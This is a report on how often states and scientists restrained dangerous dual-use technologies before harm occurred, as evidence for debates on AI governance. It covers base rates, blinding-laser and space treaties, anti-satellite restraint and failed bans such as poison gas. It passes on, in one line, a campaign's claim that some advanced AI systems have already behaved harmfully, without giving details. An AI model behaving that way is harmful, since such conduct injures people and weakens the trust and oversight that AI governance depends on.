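# How often states and scientists restrained dangerous dual-use technologies before harm occurred

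## What is being counted, and why it matters for AI

Technological restraint is a decision to limit a technology, or not to develop, deploy or use it. States have practised it through treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, the nuclear test bans and the ban on blinding laser weapons. Scientists have also adopted voluntary rules, such as those molecular biologists set for recombinant DNA at Asilomar, California, in 1975. These precedents now matter in the newer debate over whether governments and companies will restrain artificial intelligence (AI) before it does serious damage.

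Optimists in that debate appeal to the historical record. Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, write in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that "we have governed global risks before" and must now do the same for AI. Both had signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched at the United Nations in September 2025. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a set of AI uses and behaviours that nobody may permit. The campaign argues that history shows cooperation on high-stakes risks to be "entirely achievable" and that humanity has "consistently" made binding rules when inaction would have been catastrophic. It cites eight international instruments as evidence.

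Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and now head of Microsoft AI, draws the opposite lesson from history. *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Bhaskar, describes a "seemingly immutable law" by which almost every foundational technology becomes cheaper and easier to use and then spreads everywhere. He calls this proliferation the default, and gives further reasons to expect it of AI, including geopolitical competition, the money at stake and an open research culture. Yet the opening chapter ends by insisting that containment must be possible, even though it appears not to be.

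Both sides are making claims about frequency, as the words "consistently" and "almost every" show. Showing that restraint is likely requires knowing how often it happened, because a single precedent shows only that it is possible.

People are already making decisions that depend on how often states restrain dangerous technologies in time. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Preparing for coordination is a sound bet if such restraint is common, but planners need a fallback if it is rare. Success also depends on how quickly states can act. The systems they used to check one another's compliance with earlier arms treaties took decades to build, and the AI company Anthropic says "We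 don't have that long," as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

### Base rates and the reference class problem

A base rate is the share of past cases that had a given outcome, used as a first estimate for a new case. The reference class is the set of past cases that someone judges similar enough to the new one to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts gave credible warnings about 40 technologies, and that states or scientists restrained 10 of them before anyone came to harm. The base rate is 10/40, so a forecaster who knew nothing else about a forty-first such technology would start with a 25% chance that it would be restrained before it harmed anyone.

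The forecaster then learns that the new technology gives armies a large advantage and has very few producers. Of the 40 past technologies, twelve gave armies a large advantage, and states restrained one of them (8%). Ten had very few producers, and states restrained six of them (60%). Only two had both features, and states restrained one of them (50%). So the estimate is 25%, 8%, 60% or 50%, depending on which past technologies the forecaster counts, and all four figures are calculated correctly. The class with both features most closely resembles the new case, but it contains only two technologies. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99% for one restrained out of two, compared with roughly 13% to 41% for ten out of 40.

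Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Many of them used to think it was a difficulty only for frequentists, who define probability as relative frequency within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also affects versions of the other main accounts, including those that treat probability as a physical tendency or as a degree of belief. His remedy is to take conditional probability as basic. On that view, restraint has a different probability for each description, such as P(restraint | large military advantage) or P(restraint | few producers), and no single probability overall. This removes the question of which number is the true one but, as Hájek concedes, leaves open which one to act on.

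*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone, such as an insurer, who predicts many individual probabilities at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Whether states restrain AI in time is an individual case, so the honest course is to compute several rates and state what each one assumes.

Both sides also chose their cases in ways that skew the count. The eight precedents in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* are all agreements that diplomats managed to conclude. The list omits failed attempts, so it can't show how often attempts succeed. Suleyman's class of foundational technologies has the opposite bias. A technology earns the name "foundational" by spreading, so a survey of such technologies will find that nearly all of them spread, regardless of what happened to other technologies.

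Charlie Harrison, a researcher who discloses that he has joined protests against AI, criticizes Suleyman's choice of cases on different grounds. Suleyman draws mostly on general-purpose technologies, which spread across the whole economy and lead to further inventions, as electricity did. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) accepts that AI may belong in this group but argues that this doesn't settle how hard it is to restrain. Individual tinkerers developed much of the older technology, whereas a handful of very rich companies build the most advanced AI, amid rivalry between the United States and China. Harrison would therefore match cases on who develops the technology, its strategic and commercial value, and why people want to restrain it. He also finds it plausible that states will almost certainly build any technology with a strong strategic advantage eventually, but he asks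 how long that would take. A ten-year delay would be a failure on Suleyman's scale of centuries, but it might be all that a safety researcher wants.

The unit of counting can also reverse a result. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2022) reports in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* that states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned the majority. This history is one failure of restraint if we count technologies, but a couple of dozen successes if we count national programmes.

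### Dual-use, restraint and demonstrated harm

In the narrow sense, common in export control, a "dual-use" technology has both civilian and military uses. In the broad sense, common in the life sciences, it has both beneficial and harmful uses, military or not. This report uses the broad sense unless otherwise noted, which includes embryo editing and the refrigerants covered by the Montreal Protocol. The narrow sense would exclude them. Even the broad sense leaves out some of the campaign's precedents. Anti-personnel mines have almost no civilian use, and the High Seas Treaty protects marine life without restraining any particular technology.

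Restraint, as defined at the start, can take the form of a treaty, a voluntary rule, or a tacit arrangement in which rivals hold back without explicit agreement. Other definitions are narrower. Maas limits restraint to withholding a technology *indefinitely* from development, or at least from deployment, which excludes a temporary halt. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects only cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of downsides that would not have fallen on that actor directly. A state that cancels a missile because of its price therefore meets Maas's definition but not AI Impacts' criteria. The stricter test is more informative for AI, where the expected gains are large and much of the risk falls on other people, but applying it requires evidence of motive, which is often missing.

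Containment is a much stricter standard than restraint. Suleyman (2025), in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave*, defines it as a general power to control technologies, including by shutting them down, whether they are still in the laboratory or already in use. States restrained one use of lasers by banning blinding laser weapons, but they did not contain the technology, which spread into shops, hospitals and armies. Optimists and pessimists disagree partly because some count restraint and others count containment.

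Talks between rivals do not count as restraint under any of these definitions. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies these steps as confidence-building measures, which would not hold back AI innovation in either country and include no way to enforce or verify them.

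Demonstrated harm is injury or damage that has happened and that someone has traced to the technology. This excludes forecasts of harm, however well founded, and damage whose cause nobody has yet identified. The second exclusion matters for slow harms, where years can pass between the damage and the proof. Restraint is pre-emptive if the parties agree on it before the technology has caused demonstrated harm *of the kind the restraint addresses*. This qualification is needed for cases like AI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* states that some advanced systems have already behaved harmfully, and it also warns of engineered pandemics. An agreement signed tomorrow could still pre-empt engineered pandemics, though it would come too late to pre-empt the kind of harmful behavior already reported.

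### Four dates

Cases become comparable once each has the same four dates:

- First credible warning: someone with relevant expertise describes how the technology could cause the harm, in a form that decision-makers could have acted on.
- Agreement: states sign a treaty, or scientists or companies adopt a rule. Tacit restraint has no such date, only a period in which the parties hold back.
- First demonstrated harm: the earliest injury or damage of the relevant kind that someone has traced to the technology.
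- Large-scale harm: deaths or damage on the scale that the warning was about. In some cases this date is blank because it never came.

"Before harm" can mean before the first demonstrated harm or before large-scale harm, and an agreement can be dated from its signing or from the day it takes legal effect. Suppose scientists warn about a technology in year 0, states sign a treaty in year 5, doctors trace the first injury to the technology in year 6, the treaty takes legal effect in year 8, and mass casualties follow in year 15.

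| Agreement counted from | Compared with first demonstrated harm (year 6) | Compared with large-scale harm (year 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature (year 5) | 1 year before | 10 years before |
| Entry into force (year 8) | 2 years after | 7 years before |

The same history counts as early restraint in three of the four cells and as late restraint in the other. An author who wants a high success rate can get one by comparing the date a treaty was signed with the date of large-scale harm. In this example, the treaty did not stop the mass casualties, and none of the four cells records that failure.

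The interval from warning to agreement measures how quickly people acted. The French Center for AI Safety poses this as a research question in *AI Red Lines*, an agenda that accompanies its campaign, and refers to agreements that went from credible threat to global treaty in under two and a half years. The same agenda shows why the choice of harm date matters so much for AI. In it, the center expects no big warning shot (a limited disaster that alarms governments into acting) and allows that people may cross a point of no return without noticing. If that is right, past agreements that followed a limited harm and preceded a larger one offer little comfort, because the limited harm may never come. They would be much more relevant if AI caused smaller disasters first.

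### Signed, in force, obeyed, still standing

A treaty can succeed at four stages: governments sign it, enough of them ratify it for it to enter into force, the parties obey it, and it still stands decades later. People who cite precedents often conflate these stages, and the campaign's list of years mixes the first two. It dates the Biological Weapons Convention to 1975, when it entered into force, three years after governments signed it, but dates the Montreal Protocol to 1987, when governments signed it, although it entered into force in 1989. The list also includes the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning, which was never legally binding, although the campaign offers its examples as evidence that humanity makes binding rules.

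The gap between stages can be large because the probabilities multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that states sign agreements on half of the technologies that worry them, 80% of those agreements enter into force, the parties obey 60% of those, and 70% of the obeyed agreements last for decades.

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

"States restrained half of these technologies" and "states restrained a sixth of them" would then both describe the same record.

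Obedience is the hardest of the four to observe, because signature and entry into force are recorded in public documents, while states that cheat try to hide it. Outsiders rely on verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement. The campaign notes that inspectors have overseen the destruction of every *declared* stockpile under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than 72,000 tonnes. That figure excludes anything a government chose not to declare.

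### When no harm follows a ban

Suppose states ban a weapon, obey the ban for forty years, and nobody comes to harm. The ban may have prevented the harm, or the weapon may have worked badly, cost too much, been inferior to what armies already had, or been left unused because each side feared retaliation. These other explanations can also account for the ban, since governments sign most readily when they are giving up something they do not want. In that case, the lack of military interest produced both the treaty and the decades without harm, and the treaty may have changed nothing.

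The effect of a ban is a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(harm without the ban) − P(harm with the ban)

We have historical evidence only for the second term. Researchers have to estimate the first, which describes a world that did not happen, from documents, comparable cases and judgement. Harrison uses the same kind of formula for protest movements, subtracting the probability of an outcome without protests from its probability with them. His estimates range from 1–10 percentage points for stricter international rules on ozone-depleting chemicals to 40–70 points for specific British emissions cuts. He spent two to five hours researching each case and says he may have overlooked important factors, so the ranges are best read as one informed person's opinion.

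Hindsight can also make restraint look rarer than it was. Maas points out that people remember failed arms control and terrible new weapons, while technologies that nobody built get little attention. When historians do find such a case, they may assume that the technology was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. That is sometimes true, but Maas finds a few cases in which treaty commitments, international standing, public pressure or genuine concern about risk seems to have been decisive. He regards his survey as a low estimate because it can include only documented cases.

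Counting the bans that were followed by no harm gives an upper limit on how many prevented harm entirely. The count leaves out bans that only reduced harm. To credit a particular ban, a researcher needs evidence from before it was signed that the weapon worked and that at least one government wanted it.

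## Weapons restrained before they were used

In October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna banned laser weapons that blind people permanently. Campaigners who want to ban other weapons in advance often cite this agreement. The ban is also an unusually good case to study because documents from before the vote show what the weapons could do and which governments were paying for them.

### The weapons

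Armed forces use lasers mainly to measure the distance to a target and to guide bombs onto it. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) reports that roughly thirty countries took an interest in military lasers in the decades after the mid-1960s. A laser beam is silent, travels at the speed of light and needs electricity rather than ammunition. It can disable a tank by burning out the sensors the crew sees through, and it can blind an unprotected eye. Binoculars and gunsights make the injury worse because they concentrate the beam on the retina.

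Britain put a laser called the Laser Dazzle Sight on warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew it. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, calls it the only blinding laser any country had deployed. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which campaigned for a ban on blinding lasers, and she took part in the negotiations.

The United States had the largest known blinding-laser programme. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) cites estimates that it spent more than $400 million on research and testing without fully fielding a system. Five American weapons existed as prototypes. The army sent two of them, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War but used neither. The weapon closest to production was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which soldiers would mount on an M16 rifle. The army said it could burn out a human retina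 from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). On 31 August 1995 the army awarded a $16.8 million contract for the first fifty, as part of a $275 million plan to buy about 2,500.

The LCMS was officially meant to attack optical equipment, not people, but a beam aimed at a soldier's binoculars blinds the soldier and leaves the binoculars intact. In spring 1995, the Chinese arms company Norinco exhibited its own "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. Norinco's sales leaflet openly listed injuring the eyes of enemy combatants as a major application.

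### Nine years from warning to ban

In 1986, at an international Red Cross conference, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution declaring the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states with an interest in such weapons opposed it, and most others thought the idea was science fiction. Sweden tried again at the United Nations that year and the next, and met the same indifference.

Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC gathered evidence at four meetings of laser engineers, eye doctors, psychiatrists, lawyers and government officials. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better for a soldier to be blinded than killed, so participants at one meeting compared blindness with other battlefield injuries. By the last meeting most participants wanted a new protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty to which governments can attach bans on particular weapons.

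Supporters of a ban on blinding laser weapons got an opportunity in 1993, when France asked for a conference to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), mainly because of public anger about landmines. Sweden pressed the other governments to leave room for a new protocol. By January 1995, 25 countries, including Sweden, had spoken in favour of a laser ban, and only the United States openly opposed one. The conference was likely to require consensus for any new protocol, so American opposition alone could have stopped it.

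The US position changed within a few months. The news about Norinco and the LCMS convinced doubtful governments that the weapons were real. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and the Pentagon began a high-level review. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry in favour of a ban. On 1 September, one day after the army awarded the LCMS contract, Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations. Human Rights Watch welcomed the change but suspected that officials had worded the prohibition so that every existing programme could continue.

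In Vienna, Britain and the United States worried that soldiers could face war crimes charges if they accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder. Both wanted the duty to fall on states rather than on individual soldiers. The final text closely followed the American approach. On 5 October, five weeks after the contract award, the Pentagon ordered the army to stop the LCMS programme. On 13 October, the conference adopted the ban as Protocol IV of the CCW.

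### What Protocol IV bans and permits

Article 1 forbids states to use laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, or to transfer them to anyone, even if blinding is only one of the weapons' combat functions. The ban covers damage to the naked eye and to eyes behind glasses or contact lenses. Article 2 requires armed forces to take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid permanently blinding people with other lasers. Article 3 exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military laser use, including use against optical equipment.

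Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of sight. The threshold is vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes, so a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. An eye specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna advised against this measure because it gauges blurring, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a number because they wanted a way to establish violations.

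The protocol still allows armies to use laser rangefinders, target designators and dazzlers, which are meant to blind people temporarily. Armies may also use lasers to destroy drones, and some now do, according to Chapple's *Magic Bullet?*. They may even use lasers designed to kill people. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, the law professor Crootof (2015) finds this distinction between permanently blinding people and killing them "morally bizarre", though explainable.

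Production is also legal. Ten states wanted to ban it, but four objected that a ban would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate. The treatment of binoculars is also unclear. The phrase "unenhanced vision" and the exemption for optical equipment together appear to allow a weapon like the LCMS. Doswald-Beck disputes that reading, arguing that blinding a person by aiming a laser at their binoculars could not be called incidental, but the European Parliament complained of loopholes a month after the vote.

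### The record since 1995

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) took effect on 30 July 1998, and a United Nations treaty record lists 109 parties. Crootof wrote in 2015 that no signatory had violated it and no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, judged that the ban had "worked remarkably well to date".

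The protocol has no inspectors, so the evidence for compliance is mostly an absence of reported violations. That absence is much stronger evidence that nobody has used these weapons on a large scale than that nobody has them, because blinding large numbers of soldiers would be hard to hide, while a state could secretly keep prototypes in a warehouse.

Dazzlers are the weak point in the ban on blinding laser weapons. Human Rights Watch (1998) warned that an "explosion" of dazzler programmes could produce blinding weapons in disguise. Doswald-Beck notes that a laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a closer one. The best-known accusations involve dazzling in peacetime. In 2018 the Pentagon said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard said that a Chinese ship's laser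 had temporarily blinded crew members. China denied wrongdoing both times, and neither accuser alleged permanent blindness.

It is less certain that the ban came before the first injury. Doswald-Beck describes it as the first time since 1868 that states had prohibited a weapon before its use on the battlefield. But the US Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured soldiers' eyes in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, based on numerous reports of such injuries and known purchases of lasers. Rosert and Sauer accept that some variants had reached the battlefield but still class the ban as preventive. The ban counts as pre-emptive under a definition that requires harm traced to the weapon, since these injuries were only judged probable, but anyone who accepts the intelligence assessment would date the first harm several years before the ban. On either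 view, states acted before blinding became widespread.

### Model or poor precedent?

Human Rights Watch's 2015 memorandum *Precedent for Preemption* urges diplomats to ban autonomous weapons, using the ban on blinding lasers as a model. It traces how revulsion, fear for civilians, fear of proliferation and uncertainty about existing law led states to ban a weapon still in development. It adds that lawful laser technology, from guided weapons to eye surgery, continued to advance. The stigma from the ban may also have helped restrain states that never joined.

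Crootof agrees that the ban on blinding lasers has been a great success but thinks it is a poor guide to other weapons. In her view, it succeeded because these lasers were unusually easy to give up. States understood what the lasers did, the definition was narrow, and dazzlers could often achieve the same military purpose. She finds few of these features in autonomous weapons.

Much of the evidence on military usefulness supports Crootof, including evidence Human Rights Watch itself collected. Its researchers interviewed many people who worked on the American programmes in 1995 and concluded that the weapons had very limited military utility. In a major tank battle, lasers would add little to the guided weapons armies already had. In smaller operations, their size, weight, cost and unreliability were drawbacks. The 2015 memorandum also concedes that blinding lasers "would not have been a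 groundbreaking addition to warfare".

Her account explains the timing less well. Blinding lasers had just as little military value in 1986, when governments ignored the Swedish proposal, and in January 1995, when the United States still opposed a ban. The difference was the publicity about weapons nearing production and the pressure from Congress, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. Low military value made a ban possible, but governments agreed to one only after nine years and a campaign.

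Both sides also overstate some facts. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that nobody had ever produced the weapons, although its own earlier research had found five working prototypes. Crootof treats dazzlers as a substitute that made the banned weapon unnecessary, but a dazzler can also cause permanent blindness at close range. The availability of dazzlers made the ban easier to accept but also harder to police.

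The campaigners' warning about proliferation remains untested. The ICRC predicted that mass production would make blinding lasers as cheap as an ordinary rifle, while the US Army expected to pay between $85,000 and $100,000 for each LCMS. But the warning gave advanced militaries a selfish reason to agree. Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting told them their monopoly would last at most twenty or thirty years, after which their own soldiers would face the same weapon.

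### Exploding bullets and invisible fragments

The 1868 precedent that Doswald-Beck mentions began with a bullet that Russian military engineers developed in 1863 for use against ammunition wagons. It exploded on striking a hard surface. By 1867 they had a version that also exploded on contact with something soft, such as a human body. The Russian government did not want to use this bullet or to let another country gain an advantage from it, so it invited other governments to St Petersburg to ban it. In the declaration of December 1868, they agreed not to use any projectile under 400 grams that was explosive or carried flammable material in wars among themselves.

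Russia clearly had a working weapon, so this is a stronger case than a ban on an imaginary one. The claim that the ban preceded any use is weaker, since some Union troops had carried explosive musket shells in the American Civil War. The weight limit did not last. Pilots in the First World War fired explosive and incendiary bullets at balloons and aircraft, and modern armies use explosive cannon shells that weigh far less than 400 grams. A narrower rule survives against bullets that explode inside a human body.

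In 1980, states adopted the first protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a single sentence that forbids any weapon whose primary effect is to injure people with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of a bullet that leaves shards of glass in the body. The glass makes the wound harder to treat but stops the soldier no better than an ordinary bullet would, so an army gains nothing by using it. No major military power had such a weapon in service or wanted one, so the ban's excellent record is almost no evidence that it changed what anyone did.

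### Bans on weapons in empty places

During the Cold War, states agreed to three treaties that kept weapons out of places where almost nobody lived. People often exaggerate the scope of these treaties. They restrict where weapons can be placed, not the weapons themselves, so a nuclear warhead that is illegal in orbit is still legal in a silo.

| Treaty | What it forbids | What it leaves free | How parties can check |
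|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | All military measures south of 60° South, including bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests; nuclear explosions; disposal of radioactive waste | Military personnel and equipment that support science or other peaceful work | Observers from states with a vote under the treaty may enter any station at any time |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967), in orbit and elsewhere in space | Placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, or stationing them in space in any other way | Conventional weapons in orbit; missiles that pass through space on the way to a target | No inspections |
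| Outer Space Treaty (1967), on the Moon and other celestial bodies | Weapons of mass destruction, military bases, manoeuvres and tests of any weapon | Military personnel doing peaceful work | Visits to other states' stations, after notice and on a reciprocal basis |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction fixed to or placed on the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone, and facilities for storing, testing or launching them there | Submarines; conventional weapons; a coastal state's own 12-mile zone | Observation that does not interfere with other activities, followed by consultation |

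By the time the Antarctic Treaty was signed in 1959, seven countries had claimed territory on the continent, and some of the claims overlapped. The US Navy sent more than 4,000 men on an exercise there in 1946–47, and in 1952 Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. The treaty set aside the territorial claims and gave the United States and the Soviet Union access to each other's stations, at a time when neither would accept inspections at home. It has kept weapons off the continent ever since. No country had strong military reasons to put them there, but the treaty removed the fear that a rival might do so first.

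The Seabed Treaty required its parties to give up even less. The superpowers agreed not to place nuclear weapons on the seabed, but they could still keep them on submarines, which already carried nuclear missiles and were harder to find than fixed launchers would have been because they moved.

The orbital ban is harder to classify. Nobody had stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit before the 1967 treaty, but the United States had exploded one in space. In July 1962 it set off a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres up, in a test called Starfish Prime, and the radiation damaged satellites. The Outer Space Institute's *Handle with Care* (2026) includes the effects of nuclear weapon testing among the reasons the superpowers agreed new restrictions. The ban was pre-emptive if the relevant harm is a bomb falling on a city from orbit, but not if it is damage to satellites from a nuclear explosion,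 which had happened five years earlier.

Soviet engineers also found a way round the treaty. Between the mid-1960s and 1971 they tested a missile designed to put its warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full orbit. *Russian Thinking About Anti-Satellite Warfare* (2026), a study by the American think tank FPRI, describes this system as a means of evading missile defences. The US government decided that the tests did not violate the treaty because the missiles carried no nuclear warheads and did not complete an orbit. The Soviet Union put the system into service in 1969 and retired it in the early 1980s.

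### The orbital ban under strain

In February 2022, Russia launched a satellite called Cosmos 2553. American officials believe it is connected with a programme to build a nuclear weapon for destroying satellites. In April 2024, the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit and to call on states not to develop such weapons. Sixty-five other countries co-sponsored the resolution, according to the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security. Russia vetoed it and China abstained.

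Cosmos 2553 itself is probably not a weapon. SWP (2025), a German foreign policy institute, reported a consensus that it was not a live anti-satellite weapon, though American media had cited government sources who said it carried a dummy warhead. Taipei Times (2025) reported in April that the satellite had been spinning, apparently out of control, and might no longer work.

The allegations grew more specific in 2026. A US Defense Intelligence Agency report, with information current to July, stated that Russia was developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon, according to UA.News' *US intelligence says Russia is developing a satellite for nuclear weapons* (2026). In November the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the German broadcasters NDR and WDR reported intelligence warnings about a satellite called Sputnik-S, which they said Russia had stored near Moscow for years and could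 launch within 60 days, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Imprensa alemã acusa Rússia de planejar colocar armas nucleares no espaço* (2026). Western officials expect such a weapon to explode in orbit, where radiation and electromagnetic pulses could disable satellites for weeks or months. The Kremlin denied any such plan and called the claims propaganda.

IBTimes UK's *Russia's Reported Nuclear Space Weapon Could Disrupt GPS and Electricity for Millions* (2026) points out that these reports do not establish that Russia has deployed the weapon or that it works. Nearly all the evidence comes from Western intelligence agencies that have not published their sources. So as of late November 2026, Russia is alleged to be planning to break the orbital ban, but nobody has shown that it has done so. Developing the satellite on the ground would not violate the treaty, but launching it with a warhead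 on board would. That violation would be hard to prove because nobody has a right to inspect a satellite before launch. Russia could also leave the treaty legally by giving one year's notice.

Some of the strain comes from the United States, which plans to put interceptors in space as part of a missile defence system called Golden Dome. FPRI argues that this gives Russian planners a growing incentive to clear low orbits with nuclear weapons, because one explosion could destroy many interceptors and tracking satellites at once. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, also expects Golden Dome to make arms control harder. The interceptors would be legal if they carried no weapons of mass destruction. Another reported Russian weapon, which would scatter hundreds of thousands of pellets through an orbit, also appears to be legal at first sight. *Beyond Nuclear* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at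 the US military academy at West Point, examines whether other parts of the treaty might forbid it.

### Restraint without a treaty

The superpowers never signed a treaty banning conventional anti-satellite weapons, and both built them. Until 1982, the Soviet Union tested an interceptor that approached its target in orbit and exploded beside it. In 1983 it announced that it would not put anti-satellite weapons into space as long as other states also refrained. The United States destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile from an F-15 fighter in September 1985. Congress then blocked funding for further tests against objects in space unless the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 1988.

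The United States and the Soviet Union had made no formal bargain on anti-satellite weapons, but each had tied its restraint to the other's. In their 1972 arms control agreements, they had already promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance. Both also relied on satellites to warn of a nuclear attack, so a contest to destroy satellites threatened both countries.

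After the American test of 1985, states refrained from destroying satellites with weapons for about two decades, until China did so in 2007. The United States, India and Russia followed. The Russian test of November 2021 created more than 1,500 pieces of debris, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Space Command Leader Concerned Russia Developing a Nuclear Anti-Satellite Weapon* (2026). All four states destroyed only their own satellites, and the restraint on attacking other countries' satellites with such weapons still holds. U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists five years between 2017 and 2025 in which Russia launched probable prototypes of orbital anti-satellite weapons.

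The neutron bomb is a weaker example. It is a small nuclear weapon that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast, and the United States developed it to kill Soviet tank crews in a war in Germany. Critics called it a weapon that killed people and spared property. After protests in Europe, President Jimmy Carter postponed production in 1978 and said his final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev said his country had tested such a weapon but had not started producing it. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan ordered production. The United States stored the warheads on its own territory, never deployed them in Europe, and dismantled them after the Cold War.

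The restraint covered deployment and use, but not production. It is also doubtful how mutual it was, because the Soviet Union expected to attack with massed tanks rather than defend against them, and so had less use for the weapon. European public opinion probably held the United States back more than anything the Soviet Union did.

### Did states give up only what they did not want?

Much of this history fits the sceptical view that states gave up only weapons they did not want. That view is right about invisible fragments and nearly right about the seabed, but the LCMS is harder to explain. The US Army had tested the weapon, signed a contract and planned to buy thousands. The Pentagon cancelled it even though American negotiators had secured wording that arguably would have let the army keep it. Deputy Secretary of Defense John White had decided that the programme did not fit with the ban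 on blinding lasers, and the Pentagon said it hoped to stop the weapon from spreading. Still, the United States did not want the LCMS very much, because the $275 million programme was small for the Pentagon and the weapon would have had little effect on who won a war.

The objection also leaves out the effect of rivals: a government may want a weapon if it can be the only owner, yet prefer that nobody has it if the alternative is that everybody does. Russia reasoned this way about exploding bullets in 1868, and the ICRC's experts made the same case to advanced militaries about lasers. An agreement can then change behaviour even though every party is pleased to sign it, because none would have given up the weapon alone.

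A state can also come to want a weapon after signing a treaty that bans it. In 1967 the superpowers lost little by renouncing warheads in orbit, which were more expensive and harder to control than warheads on missiles in silos. Orbital warheads remained a poor weapon for most of the ban's 59 years. But armies now depend on thousands of satellites in low orbit, and a single nuclear explosion there could disable many of them. If the intelligence about Sputnik-S is correct, some Russian planners now want a weapon that the ban prohibits.

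## Restraint attempted before harm that failed

The governments that met at The Hague in 1899 banned three new weapons, namely shells filled with gas, explosives dropped from balloons, and bullets that expand inside the body. They also discussed submarines but did not ban them. By the end of the First World War, armies and navies had used gas, bombers and submarines against each other. Only the ban on expanding bullets held, and it was not pre-emptive, because British troops had already fired such bullets in India.

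Four decades after the Hague conference, physicists and diplomats tried and failed three times to restrain nuclear weapons, first before anyone had built one, then before anyone had used one, and finally before rivals raced to build them.

| Attempt | Timing | Where it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gas shells, 1899 | Before any large gas attack | States joined, then disobeyed |
| Ban on bombing from balloons, 1899 and 1907 | Before large-scale bombing | Expired in 1905; most great powers stayed out of the renewal |
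| Ban on bombing undefended towns, 1907 | Before large-scale bombing | States joined, then disobeyed or argued that it did not apply |
| Ban on submarines, 1899 | Before large-scale submarine warfare | No agreement |
| Ban on submarines, 1921–22 | After the First World War | No agreement; France did not ratify the substitute treaty |
| Rules for submarines, 1930 and 1936 | After the First World War | States joined, then disobeyed |
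| Secrecy about nuclear fission, 1939 | Before anyone had built a bomb | One laboratory refused |
| Franck Report, June 1945 | Before the first use of a bomb | The US government rejected the advice |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | After Hiroshima, before the arms race | No agreement |

### Poison gas

In the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, governments promised not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". An army could still release gas from a container on the ground, which is not a projectile. It could also fill a shell with both gas and shrapnel and argue that spreading gas was not the shell's only purpose. The promise lapsed once a country outside the declaration joined the war.

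The declaration bound Germany, France, Russia and Belgium from 1900 and Britain from 1907, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*. The United States never joined. Its naval delegate in 1899, Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that future weapons might prove decisive without causing needless suffering, according to The Trench, a website about chemical and biological weapons.

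France used tear gas grenades in August 1914, but the gas blew away. Germany fired 3,000 shells containing a chemical irritant at British troops that October, and 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians in January 1915. Neither German attack had any effect, and in January the cold turned the gas to liquid. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers at Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops.

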